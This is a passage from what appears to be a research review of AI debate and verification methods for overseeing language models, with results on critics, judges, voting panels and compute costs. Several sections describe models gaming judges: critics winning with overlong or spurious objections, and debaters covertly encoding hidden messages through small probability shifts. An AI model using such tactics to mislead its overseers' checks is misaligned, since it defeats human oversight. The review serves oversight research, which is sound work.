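Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues where critiques helped the judge. The two results are compatible because they did not select answers for their effect on the judge, so a rebuttal could change only the judge's verdict. When answers are selected that way, even a small improvement in the scores can change which of many answers is selected.

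Selection may not be the whole explanation. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack every answer, so even correct answers faced objections and needed a defence, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a correct answer. Arcadia Alignment's main judge also answered in one word without reasoning first. That probably matters less, because letting the judge reason changed little on the programming problems except when it had no critique to read.

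Training tests this kind of pressure more directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of its verdicts, and eventually of the answers, declined. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

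The two-point gain at the peak matters less than accuracy staying near that peak afterward, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training at the best moment.

The critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They say a key difference is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting the length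 of its reasoning.

Instructions to debaters can encourage the same behaviour. In one debate format, Carro and colleagues told each debater to use both logic and persuasive rhetoric, to treat winning as its main goal, and never to concede.

### Flaws that nobody can find

All these defences rely on a critic that can find the flaw in an argument. An obfuscated argument has a flaw, but finding it would take too much computation. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

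The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose a debater falsely claims that 91 is prime, and supports this with separate claims that it has no factor between 2 and 5, none between 6 and 10, and so on. A critic can easily refute the second claim, because 7 × 13 = 91. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a practical way to factor it on an ordinary computer, even though a quick test can show that it isn't prime. Both debaters then know that at least one of the claims is false, but neither can tell which.

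This critic is right, but a rule that requires critics to name the faulty step would exclude the objection. The critic could submit the result of the quick test instead, so an evidence requirement should also allow a disproof of the conclusion. For many real arguments, however, there is no such test whose result a judge could check.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to locate the flaw. Researchers proposed it in 2025, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version of its main theorem. It works as follows:

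1. The prover states an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until a person can judge the last one directly.

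In each round, the prover earns

reward = weight × direction × (outcome − estimated probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover objected that the estimate was too low, −1 if it objected that the estimate was too high, and 0 if it raised no objection. The outcome is 1 if the disputed claim is found true and 0 if it is found false. Before the last round, the system determines the outcome from the estimator's own probabilities for the smaller subclaims, which tests whether its estimates are consistent. In the last round, a person decides. The weight increases each round so that an honest prover can recover earlier losses when a false estimate is exposed.

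The estimator can defeat a false argument without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose the argument has ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 90% chance of being right. Whichever step the prover picks is probably right, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little.

The trouble is that the estimator could say exactly the same about a true argument with ten steps. Each estimate would again be off by only 0.1, but the conclusion would wrongly come out false. The protocol can't separate these two cases, so it works only for arguments that do not depend so heavily on single subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if

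chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing. The ten-step argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion every time.

Suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires discrediting at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

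#### What the theorem guarantees

If the prover knows the right answers and has a stable way to split the argument, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels of debate, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that holds its average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computation. Training for higher reward therefore favours correct answers. The signal may be faint, since ρ = 4 and three levels give a guaranteed reward of only 1/256.

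Without stability, the protocol still protects against false claims but may reject true ones. The protection holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them.

The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing the estimator requires the true answers, so a developer could not run that procedure and would have to hope that training produces a similar estimator. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so the prover must split an argument into only a few subclaims at a time.

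### Arguments that depend on single claims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. "Sensitive" here means that a few errors could change the conclusion.

One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. At the last level, a person checks the remaining subclaim.

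Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that a majority would be enough to establish it. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those 66 papers must be unsound or not support it. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her, even if he doesn't know which ones are bad.

If she instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, one bad paper could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject such an argument for being too sensitive, even if it is true.

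With d levels, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and repeated runs raise the chance. For ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims at every step, the numbers are:

| Levels | Minimum chance of detection per run | Runs for a 95% chance of detection | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |

Each run needs at most one human judgment, so even 191 runs take far less human work than checking everything. But an argument in which all 99 subclaims must be true has ρ = 99, and sampling saves no work.

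The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it applies to every individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which makes successful training harder.

Both protocols mainly assume that an honest first debater can answer the subclaims and find an argument that is not too sensitive, and that the person at the end judges correctly. The October protocol also requires both sides to accept a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority of papers. Sampling more people will not remove a bias they share about the final subclaims.

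Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on human judgments, with no information about how people reach them, because the number of judgments needed must then grow roughly as ρᵈ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a Lean proof for mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

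Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its protocol on language models.

### True claims that still mislead

A debater arguing for the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could win honestly while choosing evidence that makes the judge blame poor maintenance, even though the judge was not asked about the cause. If the bridge really is unsafe, the verdict and each piece of evidence would pass their checks.

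Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for an older protocol, from 2024, in which one debater reports a probability each round and the other may challenge it. The first debater can shift each report slightly up or down to signal something about an unrelated question. A shift of size Δ is too small to challenge in any one round, but over T rounds the information conveyed by the shifts grows roughly in proportion to Δ² × T, until the judge could work out the hidden message.

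The effect may require a very long debate. With the constants in the paper, the proof that the debater's chance of winning barely changes covers only shifts below 1/2,400, and Δ² × T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. A round in this formal model is a single step of a computation, so millions of rounds are not unreasonable, but a short exchange between chatbots would not have that many. Choosing among true arguments, as in the bridge example, does not depend on small shifts adding up over many rounds, but the theorem does not measure the effect of that choice.

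As a partial remedy, the opponent can also challenge the average error over the last W rounds. This detects persistent shifts about √W times smaller than a single-round check can, but gives the verifier more work. In the paper's analysis, a debater that shifts its reports by at least the detectable amount wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The check does not stop a debater that reports every probability accurately but chooses which true evidence to show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise list information hidden in the prover's choice of subclaims as an unsolved problem for their own protocol.

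## Can a model check models like itself?

Many of the systems described so far use copies of one model as debaters, critics and verifiers. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot catch a mistake that every checker makes. Five copies are therefore less useful than five independent checkers, but they can still help. AEGIS-D greatly reduced false acceptances with five copies of GPT-5.2.

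### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose three checkers each give a wrong verdict in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three checkers each err in 20% of cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in about 10% of cases. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, so the second and third checkers don't improve accuracy.

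Real checkers usually fall between these extremes. Suppose all three rely on the same clue in 40% of cases, and so give the same verdict, right or wrong, and their errors are independent in the rest. The errors of any two checkers then have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together.

| | Independent | Correlation 0.4 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 14.2% | 20% |
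| All three wrong | 0.8% | 8.5% | 20% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 11.9% | 20% |

Shared errors affect unanimous verdicts most. When the correlation between models' errors is 0.4, the majority is wrong about a third more often than it would be if the errors were independent, while a unanimous verdict is wrong eight times as often. Requiring full agreement can therefore be much less safe than it looks.

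Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to express this loss. For n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three checkers with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 3/1.8, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/r, which is 2.5 here. The formula is approximate because it replaces the separate correlations with their average.

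### Three roles, one model

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents on judging whether the evidence supplied with a claim supports it (groundedness). A sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences as support, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every name, quantity and relation in the claim. Each agent first gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. Fixed rules combined the final verdicts.

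The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets, and the panel judged each example in all six possible speaking orders. Ji compared the panel's accuracy with that of a single GPT-5 mini.

| Dataset | Single model | Panel | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +4.5 to +12.4 |
| Composed (four claims that must all hold) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
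| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 |

The main weakness is that the single model was GPT-5 mini rather than GPT-5.5, so the differences mix the effect of the panel with the effect of a different model, as Ji acknowledges. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on three of the datasets, the difference fell from +8.5 to −1.3 points on VitaminC and from +2.0 to −2.3 on RAGTruth, and stayed slightly negative on WiCE. Something else must have changed too, because the new single model's 90.9% on VitaminC is 5.6 points above the panel's original score, and it would be only 1.3 points above if the panel's score had stayed the same.

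Comparisons within the panel are more informative about the discussion. A program measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything the agents had written in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference, so a typical second-round argument mostly repeated earlier points. An argument with a small distance can still be useful, since correcting a single number can settle a case while barely changing the text.

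One experiment did find that reading the first round helped. On WiCE, agents that could see the earlier arguments reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for agents that could not. Both versions used the same model, so this is better evidence that discussion helps than anything in the table.

Ji proposes that discussion mainly changes how readily the agents accept a claim. On VitaminC, the panel accepted 76.4% of the supported claims and the single model accepted 58.4%, while both rejected unsupported claims about equally often. On RAGTruth, the panel rejected more unsupported claims than the single model, but also more supported ones. These patterns fit Ji's explanation, but they could equally come from a difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini.

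#### Errors that no prompt removed

If the agents' instructions caused the failures, better ones should help. Ji had a model study the panel's failures and write seven alternative versions of the three role prompts. On 120 new examples, the original version gave 64 correct verdicts and the best alternative gave 71. All seven extra correct verdicts came from cases where the original panel had abstained, which counted as an error.

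The original version and every alternative failed on the other 49 examples. The best version solved every example that any other version solved, so a vote among them could not have beaten its score. In 40 of the 49, the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported. Some of these probably came from the Composed set, where in the main test the panel recognised only 3.8% of the supported claims.

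Even the gain of seven could be due to chance, given the number of alternatives tested, although the same rewrite gained five points on a second set of 120 examples.

### Why the sceptic could not overrule the others

The sceptic had a veto, but the system checked for a majority first. If two of the three agents accepted a claim, the system accepted it without considering the veto. The veto could apply only when no two agents had given the same verdict of supported or unsupported, which required at least one agent to abstain.

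This order mattered because the advocate and the domain expert usually made the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the six datasets. On WiCE, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.93 with the domain expert's but only 0.29 with the sceptic's. The sceptic was therefore the panel's main source of a second opinion, but it was overruled whenever the other two agreed.

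With these correlations, the three agents provided about 1.4 effective votes on WiCE and 1.1 on Composed. Sharing a model could cause the correlations, but so could reading the same evidence and each other's arguments. A mislabelled example would also make all three agents appear wrong together.

If the sceptic could veto claims that the other two roles accept, the panel would reject more unsupported claims. But most of the 49 persistent errors were supported claims that the panel rejected, and a veto would cause more of these errors. Ji suggests weighting each role's vote by its measured reliability instead of using a fixed majority, but did not test this.

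### A gate on the debate's summary

Even an accurate debate can end in a misleading report. If the two sides never agree, a model writing their joint conclusion may invent a compromise that neither proposed. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) presents the Active Provenance Gate, which is designed to catch these invented compromises before anyone reads them.

The gate works on the written record of a finished debate:

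1. A writer, Gemini 3 Flash, drafts a summary of the debate and its recommendation.
2. A checker, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, decides for each sentence whether the debate's transcript and source documents support it.
3. If at least 95% of the sentences have support, the system publishes the summary.
4. Otherwise the writer receives the list of unsupported sentences and revises the draft, up to a limit of three attempts.
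5. If the last draft still fails, the system publishes a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

The support score is the number of supported sentences divided by the total. A summary of fewer than 20 sentences fails if even one sentence is unsupported. Like Tool-MAD's faithfulness score, the support score does not test whether the source is true.

Masłowski and Chudziak tested the gate on 90 simulated debates in a crisis committee with a fixed budget. Some included severe conflicts, such as contradictory measurements, to create a deadlock.

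| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Support score of the first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Support score after revision | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Debates that ended in a divergence report | 75.0% | 60.0% |

Revision more than doubled the average scores but left them far below the threshold. Since the summaries that passed scored at least 0.95, the rejected ones must have averaged no more than 0.51 in high-conflict debates and 0.34 in low-conflict ones. A slightly lower threshold would not have let them through.

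The first drafts were less well supported when conflict was low, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that ordinary summaries become unreliable mainly under severe conflict. The writer's instructions may explain much of the problem in both conditions, because they pushed it towards a consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The first drafts might have scored much better if the writer had been allowed to describe a disagreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

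#### The same model as writer and checker

In a smaller comparison of 30 runs, Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and checked the summaries, and it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts a support score of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the summaries of irreconcilable positions, so more than a third still passed. The two percentages may count different things, because 85.6% of 30 is not a whole number.

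This comparison shows that the choice of checker matters a great deal, but it doesn't show why, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is both a different model from the writer and a stronger one. Separating the two explanations would require a checker from another company with about the same ability as Flash, or summaries both written and checked by Pro.

The scoring is also circular. A language model decides which sentences lack support, the writer changes those sentences, and the same kind of checker then measures the improvement. If the checker tends to miss a certain kind of unsupported statement, the writer can raise its score by producing more statements of that kind. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this risk and say that the scores still need to be compared with human labels or independent tests.

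#### What readers preferred

A study with 33 readers offers some evidence that does not depend on the checker. For each scenario, the readers saw the debate records and two reports, one from the ordinary writer and one from the gated system, without knowing which was which. In a deadlocked scenario, 75.8% judged the gated report more faithful to the evidence, although 66.7% found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic. Average trust in that scenario was 3.27 out of 5 for the gated system's report of divergence and 2.45 for the ordinary writer's invented compromise.

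In a second scenario, on energy allocation, readers trusted the two reports about equally. Most readers were students or graduates, mainly from technical fields, and none had to act on a report under time pressure. The study therefore supports telling readers about a deadlock, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the gate separates supported sentences from unsupported ones.

### A different checker or a stronger one?

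A larger experiment separates these two explanations better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models check answers from themselves, from other models in the same family, and from other families. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured

verifier gain = precision of the accepted answers − accuracy of the answering model

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A system that keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one should improve by roughly this much.

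Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. A checker was also more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Models that solved more problems were better checkers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

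Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check their work while answering and a second check would mostly repeat the first. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Model checkers helped more with mathematics, logic and Sudoku than with factual questions. A model can easily check a finished Sudoku grid even if it could not have filled it in, but checking an obscure fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it.

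Self-checking is not always this weak. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critics were copies of the proposer, yet the successful ones judged its answers much better than a separate, weaker judge did. The models that Lu and colleagues tested were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact gains may not carry over to current systems. Neither a checker's general ability nor its accuracy as a checker reliably predicts the gain from a pairing, so it makes sense for developers to measure the gain for each one.

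### The case for mixing models

If checkers from other families catch more mistakes, debates between different models might also do better. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argued for such debates in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They had found that none of five existing debate methods clearly beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

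The proposed remedy keeps the existing debate format, but the system randomly picks GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B each time a debater writes a response. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
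| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing the two models improved every method by 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of its two single-model versions. But a user could instead run the better model alone. Compared with that, mixing scored 2.4 and 2.3 points higher with the first two methods, 0.3 higher with ChatEval, and 1.7 lower with AgentVerse.

Debate itself also adds little here. GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step, with no debate, averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, a majority vote among GPT-4o-mini's samples averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the best mixed debate.

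The strongest evidence comes from the breakdown by question, which shows that mixed debates gained mainly on questions that one of the two models could answer and the other could not. When neither model could answer, the mixed debate usually failed too. Mixing thus makes it more likely that at least one debater proposes the right answer, which a good selection procedure could then choose.

#### The mixture or the debate?

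A vote can use this extra variety without any discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three-round debates among teams of three small models to majority votes over nine separate answers from the same models in the same proportions. Voting was slightly more accurate and used less compute. Weak and middling teams often did much better on knowledge questions than their best member, by at least ten points in 19 combinations of team and task, but the gain came from the choice of models rather than the debate.

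Mixing a strong model with a weaker one can also lower performance. In six of eight cases in *The Cost of Consensus*, teams with five copies each of two models did worse than a team made up only of the better model. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7%, while Qwen debating with itself scored 58.8%. In one large exception on the same problems, Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% together, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% separately. So a mixture can do far better or far worse than its parts, and knowing that the models come from different companies is not enough to predict which will happen.

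### Different companies, similar errors

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli used nine models from seven families as judges and asked them to label 1,000 items from each of three datasets about what follows from a short text. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
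|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Nine judges were worth little more than two independent ones. On MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged about 0.44 when they came from the same family and was still 0.39 when they came from different families. The three pairs whose errors were most correlated all combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

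Some of these shared errors may be legitimate readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But ambiguity does not explain all of them, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best single judge is also slightly unfair to the panel, since a user needs known answers to find out which judge is best.

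Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger group of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Mixing today's best models may therefore add less variety than mixing weaker ones did.

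Shared errors also bias a judge's scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had gotten wrong itself. The overrating tended to be greatest for models from the judge's own company.

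Using a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of scoring model. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the instructions.

### What agreement is worth

Chang and Chang (2026) conclude from such correlations, in *TRACE*, that agreement among similar models is weak evidence unless new evidence accompanies it. They count models from different companies as similar if they learned from overlapping data. They propose a standard record of a model's claims, evidence and objections, and argue that a system should rely on the checked evidence in this record rather than on whether the models agree.

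Part of the argument rests on a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. If two ideally rational people start from the same beliefs and honestly share their probabilities until each knows the other's, they must end up agreeing, even if their conclusion is false. Chang and Chang describe extending this theorem to language models as an assumption, and their paper contains no experiment.

Kohli's results support a milder version of the claim. When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. Agreement was therefore informative, but it was much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together, while these judges were wrong in 9.1% of the unanimous cases.

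Those judges voted separately, but agreement reached by discussion deserves less trust. In Shu's experiment, one round of debate made nearly every verdict unanimous but barely changed accuracy, so most of the new agreement carried no information about which answer was right.

To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, Chang and Chang propose measuring how much of a group's change of mind coincides with new evidence:

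warranted share = change in belief during turns with new checked evidence / total change in belief

Suppose a group's confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 60% after a round in which the debaters only endorse one another, and then to 90% after someone produces a relevant document. The warranted share of the increase is 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75%. The measure cannot show that the document caused the second change, and it depends on whoever checks the evidence. A checker with the same blind spot as the debaters would count a bad document as a good reason.

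Chang and Chang also suggest repeating a debate with the roles or speaking order changed, since a verdict that depends on who spoke first is not based on the evidence. When only the speaking order changed in Ji's panel, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% on SciFact but varied by only 1.6 points on RAGTruth.

They recommend mixed panels as the remedy for correlated errors, citing Zhang and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with their warning about models from different companies. Kohli's results with nine judges suggest that the warning is more accurate. But copies of one model are slightly less redundant than Chang and Chang's argument implies, because role prompts alone gave Ji's panel 1.4 effective votes on WiCE.

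### Giving the checkers different evidence

Another way to make checkers differ is to give them different information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if every agent receives the same input and nothing outside the debate provides feedback, their messages cannot contain more information about the answer than that input does. A perfect reader of the input would therefore gain nothing from the discussion. Real models miss things, so one agent may still point out something another has overlooked, but the second agent could also find it by spending more time alone with the input.

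All three of Ji's agents read the same evidence, so they were in this position. The debaters in Tool-MAD were not, and they performed best when one searched Wikipedia and the other the web.

Separate evidence helps only if the agents share it and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also divided the clues to a problem among copies of an open model, so they had to share what they knew. Debate did better than pooling separate answers, which used less computing power. But it scored below a placebo version with mismatched message content, and below random guessing among the four options.

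## Are the checks worth their computing cost?

A debate with checks uses far more computation than a single answer. AEGIS-D, for example, could use 25 times as many model calls as a single judge. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what the same amount of computation could achieve without a debate.

### Where the tokens go

Suppose N debaters each write an opening message of L tokens, then read one another's latest messages and reply, for R rounds. In every round, each debater reads N − 1 messages, so the total reading is

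N × (N − 1) × R × L tokens

Doubling the number of debaters doubles the tokens they write but roughly quadruples the tokens they read. For example, suppose five debaters write 200-token messages for three rounds after their opening answers, and each also rereads a 100-token question every time it writes.

| Part of the debate | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 5 × 4 × 100 | 2,000 |
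| Writing messages | 5 × 4 × 200 | 4,000 |
| Reading peers' messages | 5 × 4 × 3 × 200 | 12,000 |
| Total | | 18,000 |

One separate answer takes 300 tokens, so this debate uses as many tokens as 60 separate answers. With ten debaters, the total would be 66,000 tokens. These figures are for debaters who see only the previous round. If they reread every earlier round, the five-debater total is 36,000 tokens, according to a formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, because the number of tokens read then grows with the square of the number of rounds.

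The computation a verifier adds depends on how often the system calls it. A verifier that reads the question and one answer, then writes a 100-token verdict, uses 400 tokens per call. Checking only the final answer adds about 2% to the example's token count, while checking all 20 messages adds 8,000 tokens, or 44%. Requiring evidence also makes the messages longer. If every message includes a 50-token quotation, the debaters write 1,000 more tokens and read 3,000 more, which adds 22%.

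### The price of an accepted right answer

The counts that Cheng and colleagues report for AEGIS-D show what a strict gate can cost. At 25 calls for each of the 195 candidate answers, the debate used at most 4,875 calls. It accepted 37 of the 58 right answers in an average run, so the cost was at most

4,875 / 37 ≈ 132 calls per right answer accepted

The single judge used 195 calls and accepted about 30 right answers, or 6.4 calls for each. The debate used between 53 and 132 calls for each right answer it accepted. This figure is a range because a unanimous vote could end a debate after two rounds, or ten calls. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, since an agent in a debate reads more than a single judge.

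To decide whether the debate is worthwhile, a developer has to look at what the extra calls achieved. At most 4,680 of them produced about 6.7 more right answers and 21.7 fewer wrong ones. The debate is therefore worth its cost if

6.7 × value of a right answer + 21.7 × cost of a wrong answer > 4,680 × cost of a call

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the checks are worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than the cost of about 165 calls, or $1.65 at one cent per call. A question in a benchmark that many laboratories will use could easily be worth that much, but a chatbot's reply to a casual question probably isn't.

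A person could instead check all of the roughly 55 answers that the single judge accepted, 25 of which were wrong. The debate would cost less than this if one human check cost more than about 85 calls, as it usually would for olympiad-level problems. The comparison is rough because the debate still accepted three wrong answers but also accepted nearly seven right ones that the single judge had rejected.

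Both methods use more calls per accepted right answer when right answers are rare. If only one candidate in ten were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the debate would use up to 392 calls for each right answer it accepted, compared with 19 for the single judge.

A developer could also use the extra calls to ask the same judge repeatedly. In the ablation by Sun and colleagues, repeated checking alone explained part of the fall in false acceptances. Comparing a debate with a single call therefore attributes gains to the debate that come from extra computation.

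### Debate against one model with the same budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a debate with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much computation. Under this rule, failing to beat a baseline that used no more computation is enough to rule out a gain.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that, across 23 small models, debate among copies of one model beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 6.6 on MMLU, but had no advantage over a nine-answer vote.

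A single model can also use the budget for one longer chain of reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single model with five multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts in sequence. The single model and each design had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer. In the debate design, two debaters answered separately and criticised each other, and another model call produced the final answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two tests.

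| Cap on thinking tokens | Single model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate was clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. From 5,000 tokens upwards, the gap was less than a point. The comparison favors debate because the token cap excludes the messages debaters read, which usually take up the largest share of their computing.

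Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the harder test, its debates beat a single answer by 3 to 5 points at every cap from 1,000 tokens up. Gemini models working alone tended to end their reasoning well before the cap. A prompt that asked for more analysis before answering reduced the gap to between 0 and 3 points.

A single model can also lose its advantage when its source material is badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's context with random ones, a chain of workers that passed notes along beat the single model. The single model stayed ahead when they replaced only 30% of the tokens or only added irrelevant sentences. They did not run this test on debate.

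Reading can lower accuracy directly when each debater has a fixed number of tokens for both reading and thinking. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, describe this trade-off as

room to think = total window − question − (n − 1) × message length − fixed overhead

where n is the number of debaters. With a window of 1,200 tokens, a 100-token question, 200-token messages and no overhead, three debaters have 700 tokens each to think. Six have only 100, which may be too few to finish a solution. Across 980 combinations of window and group size, a vote without discussion matched or beat debate in 93%, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the window was large.

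### Revising alone for fewer tokens

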